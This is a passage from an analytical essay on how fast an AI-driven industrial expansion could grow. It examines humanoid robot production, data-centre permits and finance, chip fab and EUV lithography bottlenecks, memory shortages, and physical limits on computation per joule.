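Binder's model has more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. To check whether this is plausible, Binder compares it with an Epoch AI study of what robot makers could supply, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Denain and Rivière suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and estimate how many humanoids the world could be making three years later. They assume that human managers and workers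 run the expansion, without help from superintelligent AI or the robots themselves.

Most parts of a humanoid robot are plentiful, but precision reducers are scarce. These gearboxes turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid needs six of the planetary type, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if humanoid makers bought them all. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand jumped suddenly, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Building the factories would add six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

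Denain and Rivière are more cautious overall than the figure of 5 to 15 million robots a year that Binder cites. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would need unusually good luck. If production reached 10 million a year after three years and doubled in the fourth, about 20 million robots would be built in total, the same as in Binder's model. On the cautious path, the total would be roughly 3 to 6 million. Binder's robot numbers therefore match the optimistic end of the Epoch AI range. Robots that help build robots could make up the difference, but Denain and Rivière expect this to matter only after the first few waves of production.

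Newer counts show humanoid production growing as fast as before. Denain and Rivière put the 2025 total at about 16,000, doubling every six months. At that rate, the total for the first half of 2026 would be about 21,000. The market researcher IDC counted more than 19,000 from China alone in that period, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). China's 77.9% share implies a world total of about 24,000. Denain and Rivière warn against extrapolating the trend, because most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, not for work.

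The research firm Berg Insight forecasts that humanoid robot production will reach the levels in Epoch AI's demand-shock estimate about a decade later than Epoch AI's estimate does, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). Berg Insight's forecast implies that shipments will double about every 19 months from now on. The two estimates differ mainly in whether they assume that robots suddenly become useful for most manual work.

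### Permits, lenders and voters

Binder's planner needs no building permits or loans. Data-centre developers need both, and in the autumn of 2026 they had trouble with each.

On November 3, US voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the measures that passed. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Nine of the 40 votes were only advisory, and most of the others bind a single town, so a developer can often build in the next town.

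State governments could do more. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in data-centre construction, as Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, and the governor-elect of Texas had urged a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. UBS analysts estimated that pauses could put around 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). If US capacity would otherwise have doubled that year, losing 30% of the additions would reduce growth to 70%. At that pace, a doubling would take about 16 months instead of 12, which is a substantial delay but far short of a halt.

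Investors reacted within two days. On November 5, shares in chip makers and data-centre companies fell sharply, and the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, reached a record. Shares fell again later in the month. The industry is exposed to such changes in investor sentiment because it no longer pays for its own expansion. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites a European Central Bank finding that AI spending had pushed free cash flow below zero at most of the large US cloud companies in 2026. These companies increasingly borrow to fill the gap.

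The share prices are weaker evidence than the votes. Rising interest rates and a scandal at Nvidia also contributed to the falls, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue had still more than doubled in a year. Falling share prices reflect investors' fears, but developers may keep building anyway. Croucher compares the situation with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, which ended in many bankruptcies, although demand eventually caught up and the networks remained useful. A financial crash can delay construction for years, but most of what companies have already built remains.

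### What an arms race would change

Finance would probably be the first limit on growth to disappear. Ten-year US government bonds yielded nearly 5% in November 2026. An automated economy that can grow by more than half each year could in principle pay lenders many times as much, and if a robot earns back its price in six weeks, its owner soon has no need to borrow. Financing would be hardest at the start, when investors have to believe in returns that no one has yet seen. Their doubts could delay growth by years. In Binder's simple model, the first doubling comes about seven years later when only 0.1% of GDP goes into automation than when 13% does.

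Permits depend on governments, which can change the rules. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) already ordered agencies to speed up their approvals. In an opinion article, *How Trump can fight data center bans*, Overcash (2026) argues that the president already has the legal power to override state moratoriums. Courts might not accept that argument in peacetime, but governments have gone much further in wartime. During the Second World War, the United States converted car factories to military production, and Denain and Rivière find that growth in its yearly output of fighter planes rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year. In a similar emergency, governments would probably override local planning rules.

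Public opposition may be harder to overcome, and the money from high returns would not necessarily end it. Data centres already bring towns tax revenue, but voters rejected them anyway, partly over electricity bills. An industrial explosion could make that grievance worse at first. Binder's model assumes a planner who protects today's living standards, but in a real market, investors would outbid households for materials and construction workers. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise before they fall, so people would pay more before they saw much benefit from the boom.

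Rivalry between countries would also weaken this brake. Once output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and few governments would let a rival get that far ahead because of local objections. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian states have an advantage here and could become industrially dominant even if they lose the race to AGI. Voters could still slow the whole process if their country had a long lead or if rival governments agreed to wait. Otherwise, their opposition would mostly affect where factories are built.

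## Chip factories

An arms race could remove permit rules and financing problems, but an advanced chip factory would still take years to build and equip. Binder's input-output tables are little help in estimating the delay, because they treat a chip factory as an average electronics plant. The delay depends on how chips are made and on the few companies that supply the machines.

### From wafer to accelerator

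An AI chip is made on a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across. The fab builds up the circuits in layers, repeating much the same cycle for each one. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating, a solvent washes away the parts that the light has changed, and a reactive gas etches away the film wherever the coating is gone. Other machines then clean and flatten the surface for the next layer. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD finding that making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals. A wafer spends about three months in the fab.

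The finest patterns on a chip need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. An EUV machine produces this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and focuses it with mirrors in a vacuum, because air and glass would absorb it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026, *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*). ASML relies on the German company Zeiss for the optics.

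A processor also needs fast memory close by. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips with thousands of vertical wires running through it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of it. Packaging then joins the memory to the processor. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading AI processors, mounts both on a slice of silicon with far denser wiring than a circuit board. It calls this CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate".

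Server makers add power supplies, networking and cooling, and a data-centre operator installs the finished machines. Chips take a quarter or two to enter service after they are sold, so an accelerator is in use no sooner than six months after its wafer entered the fab, even with no queue at any stage.

Few of these suppliers can replace one another. A fab needs a complete line of machines that engineers have tested together, along with spare parts and people to service them. The scarcest stage limits the output of the whole chain, so extra EUV machines don't help a fab that is short of etching tools, and extra processors are useless without memory.

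### How long a fab takes

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a fab usually takes three to five years to build. A leading-edge plant costs $10 billion to $25 billion, mostly for machines. An EUV machine arrives more than a year after the customer orders it and takes a few more months to install, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* (2026). A new fab's yield, the share of its chips that work, starts low, and at the leading edge engineers typically need another one to two years to raise it.

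Binder's main growth estimates assume about a year of construction, but a fab takes at least three times as long. One way robot crews could shorten this is by working day and night, but human crews already work in shifts around the clock at nearly all of TSMC's new plants, according to supply-chain reports relayed by Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026).

The delay also grows with the amount of extra output buyers want, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). For a modest increase, a chip designer can negotiate for more of TSMC's existing capacity, which takes months to years. A larger increase requires new fabs, which take three to five years. Multiplying the size of the industry could take more than a decade, because it would also require more power plants, neon for the lasers, trained engineers and "tools to build the tools". That estimate is based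 on human labor. AGI would remove the need to train engineers, but not the need to build the tools that make other tools.

### Output and expansion plans in late 2026

ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026). In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 standard EUV machines. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. These targets had risen since April, when, according to a news report carried by SemiWiki, ASML expected to ship 60 machines in 2026 and to have capacity for 80 in 2027.

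ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, described 65 machines as an increase of more than 50% on the year before, according to the earnings-call transcript *ASML Holding NV*, though an increase from 48 to 65 is about 35%. A newer type of machine prints even finer patterns, but Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says* (2026) puts the number shipped worldwide in the low single digits.

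| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines per year | 48 | about 65 | about 85 (planned) | about 110 (under study) |
| CoWoS wafers per month | 70,000 | over 130,000 | about 200,000 (target) | no figure |

The packaging figures are less certain than ASML's because they come from equipment suppliers cited by Eastmoney, not from TSMC. Other estimates are close. TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reports that the bank Mizuho raised its 2026 estimate from 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, and some in the market expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027.

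Packaging capacity nearly doubled in 2026, while the supply of EUV machines grew by about a third. Shorter lead times probably explain part of the difference. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*), while an EUV machine takes more than a year. Packaging also needs less precise machines.

Despite this growth, TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By September, TSMC was also short of capacity for its two most advanced generations of chips (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Wafer capacity grows more slowly than packaging capacity. SEMI, the industry's trade association, earlier projected that leading-edge capacity would grow by 14% a year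 and total chip capacity by 7%.

In October, ASML warned that its planned output would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028 (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand*, 2026). Some customers already want to order machines for 2029 and 2030. But Nordqvist cautions in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026) that the projected shortfall is based on customers' forecasts, which can change before ASML delivers the machines.

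If EUV output grows by only about 30% a year, the computing power of AI chips cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long without other sources of growth. Some of the difference comes from better chips and from upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers. Much of the rest comes from giving AI a larger share of production, which cannot continue indefinitely. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI forecaster Romeo Dean, estimates that Nvidia used about 20% of TSMC's capacity in 2025. If AI chips went from that share to all of TSMC's wafers, their output would grow fivefold. This shift could still add to growth for some years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, provided that investment continues.

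### The memory shortage

Demand for memory chips exceeds what factories can make. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now tie up about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. It expects the cheapest phones to be affected most, with sales of phones priced under $200 falling from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

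Memory makers could not expand fast enough to serve everyone, so AI companies got much of their extra memory by outbidding phone and computer makers. According to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, ASML expected its sales of systems for memory production to rise by 75% in 2026, compared with 25% for advanced processors. These machines should ease the shortage, but memory makers still have to install them and bring them into full production, and IDC expects phone and PC shipments to fall again in 2027.

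Outbidding other customers works only up to a point. Once AI has half of the world's memory, taking the rest would only double its supply and would leave none for anyone else. Rising prices can also make output seem to grow faster than it does. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* finds that the chip market is growing by only 11% after adjusting for inflation, and that higher prices account for most of the headline growth. It attributes those prices partly to the shortage and partly to changes in the structure of the industry, including the end of the steady cost declines of Moore's law.

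### The case that AGI would add little

An engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States argues that AGI would speed up chip production only modestly. The engineer estimates that AI that did all office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth rate of chip production by 20 to 30% over the next two to three years. Leading-edge capacity would then grow by 17 or 18% a year instead of 14%, and would double in a little over four years instead of 5.3.

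The supply of chipmaking tools could limit how fast chip factories expand. ASML makes about 65 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines a year, and one engineer puts the lead time at 12 to 18 months. AI could redesign the machine or plan its assembly in an afternoon, but ASML's suppliers would still have to grind the optics and build the other specialised parts, and technicians would have to calibrate and test each machine.

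Yield is a hard problem for AI because no simulation captures all the interactions between process steps. A small change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day. Engineers therefore have to process real wafers, see what went wrong and try again. If each wafer takes three months, a fab can complete only four to eight full rounds in the one to two years that a new process usually needs. A fab can test many changes at once, and AI could choose them better, but each round would still take about as long.

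The engineer doubts that humanoid robots would change much. Machines already move and process the wafers in leading-edge fabs, so people mostly do maintenance and repairs. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could do enormous damage, and fab owners would want months of testing before trusting robots with this work. Construction also involves delays, such as the month or so that concrete often takes to reach full strength.

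These observations come from an engineer who works with the machines, and the point about yield is especially strong. The 20 to 30% figure is much weaker, and the engineer calls it a guess, despite being 70 to 80% confident in the analysis of the bottlenecks.

ASML's recent progress also suggests that the figure is too low. The engineer would reconsider if AGI helped ASML go from 65 to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years. Without AGI, ASML may reach about 110 in that time, roughly a third of that increase. It is also cutting the time it takes to build and test a machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, by testing less and moving clean-room space from research to production. That would allow about 40% more machines from the same floor space. Some of these gains can happen only once, since ASML cannot keep cutting tests, and using research space for production may delay the next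 generation of machines. Still, ASML found these gains within a few quarters once demand was high enough.

Skilled workers may also be scarcer than the engineer thinks. US chip plants are short of technicians, but the engineer expects training to solve this because entry-level courses take only 8 to 10 weeks. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt (2025) instead identify a lack of skilled people as the main limit over the next decade. If they are right, AGI would remove the industry's main limit.

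Negele and colleagues think chip factories are unlikely to supply more than 10^36 operations in total by 2034, but this limit is loose. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 10^30 operations a year if they all ran at full speed. Even if that stock tripled every year until the end of 2034, total operations would reach only about 2% of the limit.

### Starting more fabs to make up for long delays

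In a comment on Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder told the reader who feared a chip bottleneck that chips need little capital and that extra plants can offset long delays. This reply also applies to the fab engineer's argument. Binder also distinguished how fast production can grow with existing equipment from how fast it could grow once the economy has the right equipment. Binder's claim is about the later stage, while the engineer's estimate covers the first two or three years, so both could be correct.

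The lag formula gives a rough cost for the compensation. Suppose a fab takes four years to build and the builders commit materials evenly over that time, so the average wait is two years. In an economy growing at 0.59 per year, Binder's rate with today's methods, each fab would cost about 3.3 times as much (e^(0.59 × 2)) relative to the size of the economy. That is expensive but probably affordable, since Binder's modeled economy still doubled in 1.5 years, before counting other lags, when all robots and computing were made ten times as costly.

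If the economy grew at 0.59 per year, chip production would have to increase 1.8-fold a year to keep up. Because a fab takes four years to build, builders would have to start more than ten for each one they finished. In 2026 they could not get enough EUV machines even for the fabs they had planned. ASML, which makes those machines, plans for growth of about 1.3-fold a year, so better chips or more productive machines would have to supply the rest.

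Another reader of Part 1 asked whether Binder's critics meant all chips or only the most advanced ones. The reader suggested that EUV machines might be hard to multiply, but that production of chips with larger features should be much easier to expand. ASML already makes about twice as many of its best deep-ultraviolet machines, an older type, as EUV machines. It expects to have capacity for about 130 of them in 2026 and plans to add 30% for 2027. Sterling and Vifflin note that Chinese customers, whom export rules bar from buying EUV machines, make relatively advanced chips with machines less capable than these. Robots might run on such chips, though they would use more energy per operation. An automated economy could then keep growing even if the supply of the best AI chips fell behind.

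Binder is less sure about chips than about steel or solar power. In Part 4 he finds it plausible that robots, vehicles and silicon chips could limit growth more than energy does, but says they are "harder to reason about from first principles". He estimates that a fab making silicon power switches, which are far simpler than processors, would have to run for 151 days before the energy passing through it equalled the energy used to build it, compared with 16 days for an aluminium smelting cell designed for fast growth. His estimate for today's semiconductor industry is 235 days.

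### Fab spending and chip revenue

Money should be no obstacle to building more fabs. Patel and Dean calculate that TSMC spent about $150 billion on plants and equipment over five years. If Nvidia used a fifth of that capacity and the plants lost their value over five years, Nvidia's share was $6 billion a year, compared with its revenue of about $200 billion in 2025. Buyers already pay so much for AI hardware that they could easily finance far more factories, a situation Patel and Dean call a "fab CapEx overhang". Nvidia's 2025 earnings would have covered three years of TSMC's capital spending.

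Nvidia's revenue covers much more than fabs, including chip design, software, memory and the profit that comes from having few rivals. But the ratio is more than 30 to 1, so the cost of fabs would look small even after a large correction. A reader of the post raised a better objection, that the figures are not enough to determine whether TSMC's existing fabs will meet demand.

The overhang can also support the opposite conclusion. If buyers have had strong reason to pay for more capacity, and the supply of EUV machines still grows by only about a third a year, something other than money must be limiting it. The cause could be physical delay or caution, since toolmakers have to commit to an expansion years before they know whether demand will last. Evertiq reported that ASML planned capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, but ASML shipped barely half that number in 2025. It could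 probably have made more by now if it had been sure of selling them. An arms race, or a government guarantee to buy the output, would remove that doubt.

Toolmakers must also expand their own facilities. ASML has broken ground on a new site in Eindhoven that it says will eventually cover about 350,000 square metres and have room for up to 20,000 workplaces. Full automation would make many of those workplaces unnecessary, but ASML would still need clean rooms to build its machines.

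### Terafab

Elon Musk is trying to secure more chips through Terafab, a fab project in Texas that is meant to supply two of his companies, SpaceX and Tesla. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in July 2026 that the toolmaker's expansion plans for 2027 and 2028 take Terafab's needs into account, which suggests that ASML takes the project seriously. However, two Reuters reports from the same day differ on the fab's status. One says Musk "is building" it, while the other calls it "planned", and neither mentions any chip production.

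If Terafab takes the usual three to five years from the middle of 2026, it will make its first chips between 2029 and 2031, and good yields could take longer. Musk's companies may well build the shell faster, as Tesla did with its Shanghai car factory, but they would still have to wait for EUV machines like everyone else. In July, Fouquet said customers had booked nearly all of ASML's capacity through 2027. Until ASML can make more, a new chipmaker mostly competes with TSMC, Samsung and Intel for the existing supply.

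### How delay limits growth

The lag formula also shows how quickly a chip industry could grow by reinvesting its own output. Imagine that the industry trades all its chips for new tools, and that each tool repays its cost after half a year of running. If new tools started work the moment the industry paid for them, it could grow at a rate of 2 per year and double in about four months. Now suppose that 18 months pass between paying for a tool and getting chips from it:

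g × 0.5 × e^(1.5g) = 1

A growth rate of 0.7 per year solves this equation, because 0.7 × 0.5 × e^1.05 ≈ 1. At that rate, the industry doubles every 12 months. Shortening the lag to six months raises the rate to 1.13 per year and reduces the doubling time to about 7 months.

| Lag | Doubling time if tools repay their cost in 6 months | Doubling time if they do so in 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 months | 0.8 months |
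| 3 months | 5.9 months | 2.2 months |
| 6 months | 7.3 months | 3.1 months |
| 18 months | 11.9 months | 6.2 months |

The three-month row is roughly the best case for today's production process, because a wafer spends that long in the fab even if the tools arrive immediately. When the lag is 18 months, making the tools pay for themselves five times as fast only halves the doubling time. If ASML's faster assembly cut the 18-month lag by six weeks, the doubling time would fall by only about half a month.

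The payback time of six months is only an illustration, but it seems reasonable given Patel and Dean's numbers. A fifth of TSMC's five-year investment is $30 billion. Patel and Dean estimate that TSMC's 2025 revenue from AI chips is also around $30 billion, which implies a payback time of about a year at TSMC's prices. At Nvidia's prices, with revenue of $200 billion, it would be about two months. Neither estimate subtracts running costs, and both payback times would be longer if a large supply of new chips lowered prices.

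The chip industry could grow faster than shown in the table if the rest of the economy paid for new fabs and tools, as investors do now. Outside money would help the toolmakers' suppliers less. To make more mirrors, Zeiss needs more machines for polishing and measuring them, and the companies that build those machines need equipment of their own. If one of these suppliers can expand only slowly, extra spending elsewhere will not produce more EUV machines until engineers find another way to make the part.

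## Computation per joule

Chip factories and power stations are slow to build, but compute can also grow by getting more operations from each joule of electricity. If a data centre replaces its chips with ones that do twice as many operations per joule, the same grid connection supports twice the compute. Efficiency has doubled about every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). AI's power needs have doubled twice as often, so efficiency gains have supplied about a third of the doublings in compute.

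### Where the energy goes

Most of an AI model's computation consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. The chip uses energy to switch the transistors that do the arithmetic and to charge and discharge the wires that carry numbers to them. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists the energy used for each on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. The table converts these figures to picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit number or operation.

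| What the A100 does | Picojoules | Equivalent in matrix operations |
|---|---|---|
| One operation in a matrix unit | 0.7 | 1 |
| One operation in a general-purpose unit | 13 | 19 |
| Fetch a number from memory beside the core | 25 | 36 |
| Fetch a number from the chip's shared cache | 75 | 108 |
| Send a number to another chip | 128 | 183 |
| Fetch a number from high-bandwidth memory | 210 | 300 |

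The energy needed for memory also falls more slowly than the energy needed for arithmetic. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses energy figures for the newer H100 that are 26% lower than the A100's for arithmetic but only 11% lower for high-bandwidth memory.

Chips avoid most of the energy needed to move data by using each number many times once it has arrived. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured the energy Nvidia's B200 used to multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices. Moving data took only 17.9% of the energy, excluding the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits, and less than a quarter of that share went to reading high-bandwidth memory. The B200 did 1.1 trillion 8-bit operations with about 0.4 joules, or 2.8 × 10^12 per joule.

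Writing an answer for a single user is much less efficient than serving many users at once. The chip's matrix units work on blocks of a fixed size, and when there are few users, most of each block is zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found cases in which an A100 did 64 operations for every useful one. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that differences in how busy the chips are can change energy use three- to fivefold.

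Epoch AI estimates that only about 40% of a data centre's electricity at peak reaches the AI chips, because of overhead. Nvidia rates a 100-megawatt site with its newest chips, Rubin, at 7 × 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision. That is 7 × 10^12 operations per joule for the whole site, though real workloads rarely reach rated speeds.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must produce heat. A bit of unknown value can be in either of two states. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of possible states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The bit's entropy therefore falls from k ln 2 to zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, and at temperature T this takes heat of at least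 T times that amount:

E ≥ kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

At room temperature (300 kelvin), one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

Comparing this with a chip requires knowing how many bits an operation erases. Forethought assumes about ten for 8-bit arithmetic. Each operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, which erases eight bits, and intermediate steps erase a couple more. The ceiling is then 3.5 × 10^19 operations per joule. In Liu and colleagues' test, the B200 used enough energy per operation for about 120 million erasures, 12 million times the minimum. Forethought uses a rounder figure of 10^13 operations per joule for today's efficiency and estimates that it could improve by about six orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

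No practical chip is likely to reach Landauer's limit of kT ln 2, partly because its switches must be reliable. A switch holds its state behind an energy barrier E, and random thermal motion carries an electron over the barrier with probability e^(-E/kT). If E is kT ln 2, that probability is one half and the stored bit is useless. An error rate of one in 10^15 needs a barrier of about 35 kT, or 50 times Landauer's limit.

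Speed is another reason. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that a computer can reach the limit only by working infinitely slowly. Physicists have confirmed the limit with trapped ions and tiny magnets, but ordinary memory cells seem unable to reach it at any speed. In the experiments in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025), the cells stayed above the limit even when erasure was effectively infinitely slow, because they could not start in thermal equilibrium.

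### How far present chip technology can go

Forethought estimates that chip makers could gain about two of the six orders of magnitude with the present technology, CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor). It takes this figure from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), so the two estimates are not independent.

Ho and colleagues add up two costs:

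energy per operation = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per metre × voltage²

For 4-bit arithmetic, Ho and colleagues start from a multiplier with about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in each operation. That gives 30 switches per operation, or as many as 3,000 with control circuits and other overhead. Each switch uses between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules and also charges one wire, 12.5 to 190 nanometres long. With every quantity in the middle of its range, the switches and the wires each use a little over 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, which allows about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. When they sample from the full ranges, they get a lower central figure, 4.7 × 10^15, because the larger of the two energies makes up most of the total.

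One estimate puts the limit on energy efficiency at about 200 times the H100's 16-bit efficiency, assuming that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. The estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain could be from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

| | 8-bit operations per joule |
|---|---|
| B200 chip, measured | 2.8 × 10^12 |
| Rubin data centre, rated | 7 × 10^12 |
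| CMOS limit (Ho and colleagues, converted to 8 bits) | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| Landauer's limit with ten erasures per operation | 3.5 × 10^19 |

The energy used in a chip's wires is proportional to the square of the voltage, which is now about 0.7 volts. Ho and colleagues cite some estimates of about 0.2 volts for the best voltage, below which leaking current wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. Running at 0.2 volts would cut the wires' energy twelvefold. They also cite an argument that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, which would only halve it. Lower capacitance would also save energy, but the wires' capacitance per metre did not fall meaningfully between 2007 and 2022.

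If computation per joule grows 40% a year, a 200-fold gain takes about 16 years. AI researchers might get there much sooner, but the gain would still amount to nearly eight doublings of compute on a fixed power supply. By comparison, Forethought's ceiling for AI's power use on Earth allows about 18 doublings.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that erases nothing could go below it. An ordinary adder turns 2 and 3 into 5 and loses the inputs. A reversible adder outputs both 5 and 3, so the 2 can be recovered by subtracting 3 from 5. The circuit must also change voltages gradually, so that it recovers the electrical energy in its transistors and wires instead of losing it as heat.

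Reversible chips have to run slowly to save energy. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the reversible-chip company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that running at half the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter, so two such chips do the work of one for half the power. If the same relationship held at much lower speeds, a hundredfold saving would take a hundred times as many chips for the same work. That makes little sense while chips are scarcer than electricity, as they were in 2026, but it would make more sense once factories could make chips in abundance and power or cooling had become the limit. Quanta Magazine (2025) adds that chips running slowly enough might need less cooling and could sit closer together, which would save materials and space. Leakage probably limits how much energy slowing down can save, since a slower chip leaks for longer during each operation.

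Hardware that reuses energy is at an early stage. Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The energy efficiency of conventional chips improves by about that much in a year.

### Heat on the chip

Even an efficient chip has to get rid of its heat through a small surface. Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, worked out how much heat the smallest and fastest possible switches would produce. If a switch uses only kT ln 2, quantum uncertainty prevents it from being smaller than about 1.5 nanometres or switching in less than about 0.04 picoseconds. A square centimetre has room for 4.7 × 10^13 of these switches. If all of them switch as fast as they can, the heat per square centimetre is:

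4.7 × 10^13 × 2.9 × 10^-21 joules / (3.7 × 10^-14 seconds) ≈ 3.7 million watts

At this size, electrons also tunnel through the barrier, so it has to be higher, which raises the power density to between 5 and 10 megawatts per square centimetre. The surface of the sun, by comparison, emits about 6,000 watts per square centimetre. Zhirnov and colleagues put the practical limit for cooling a chip at several hundred watts per square centimetre, and the ultimate limit for liquid cooling at about 1,000. The ideal switches would therefore have to be thousands of times slower, or thousands of times more thinly spread, than quantum mechanics allows.

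Refrigeration would not save energy. At 100 kelvin, Landauer's limit is a third as high, but even an ideal refrigerator needs two joules of work to move each joule of heat back up to room temperature, so the total stays the same. For very small switches, the total rises, because cooling does not stop tunnelling. Zhirnov and colleagues assume that every switch turns its energy into heat, so reversible switches might use less. In *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata*, Lent, Liu and Lu (2006) studied how much power reversible molecular circuits would use.

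Today's chips are much closer to the cooling limit than to the quantum limit. An H100 draws 700 watts and has a processor of 8.1 square centimetres, which works out to about 86 watts per square centimetre. Better cooling could raise this power density perhaps tenfold. Beyond that, a square centimetre of silicon can do more computation only if each operation uses less energy. Greater efficiency therefore reduces the chip area needed as well as the power, unless it comes from running the chips more slowly.

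### Which gains need new fabs

Some savings need no new hardware. Owners can keep their chips busier, and programmers can write code that moves less data. Liu and colleagues' program used 5.6% less energy than the best version in Nvidia's library. It also finished 5.2% sooner, because the B200 chip was running at its power limit and saving energy let it run at a higher clock speed. Better algorithms could save far more energy.

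Existing fabs can make new chip designs, but producing and deploying the chips takes at least six months. Much of the past gain in efficiency came from using fewer bits per number. Rubin does nearly nine times as many 4-bit as 16-bit operations per joule, but there is little room to go below four bits. Designers could also remove some of the control circuitry that makes chips flexible. Ho and colleagues think the H100 has around ten times as many transistors per operation as the arithmetic strictly needs.

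Ho and colleagues' 200-fold estimate does not depend on removing that circuitry. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. If a third of them serve those operations and a tenth of that third switch each time, an operation takes about 5,000 switches. Scaled down to 4 bits, it takes about 300, which is already the middle of their range for an ideal chip. Nearly all of the 200-fold gain must therefore come from using less energy per switch and from shorter, lower-voltage wires, both of which need new manufacturing processes. New tools and low early yields would delay these gains, and new fabs might too.

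Reversible chips may not need a new kind of fab. Vaire made its first test chip with an existing 22-nanometre process, according to eeNews Europe, although the chip's logic was deliberately simple. But reversible chips that run slowly would need many more wafers for the same output, which would add to the demand for fabs.

Replacing old chips should cause little further delay. If the stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than two years old provide at most 16% of it, so a more efficient design can provide most of the stock within two years of reaching full production.

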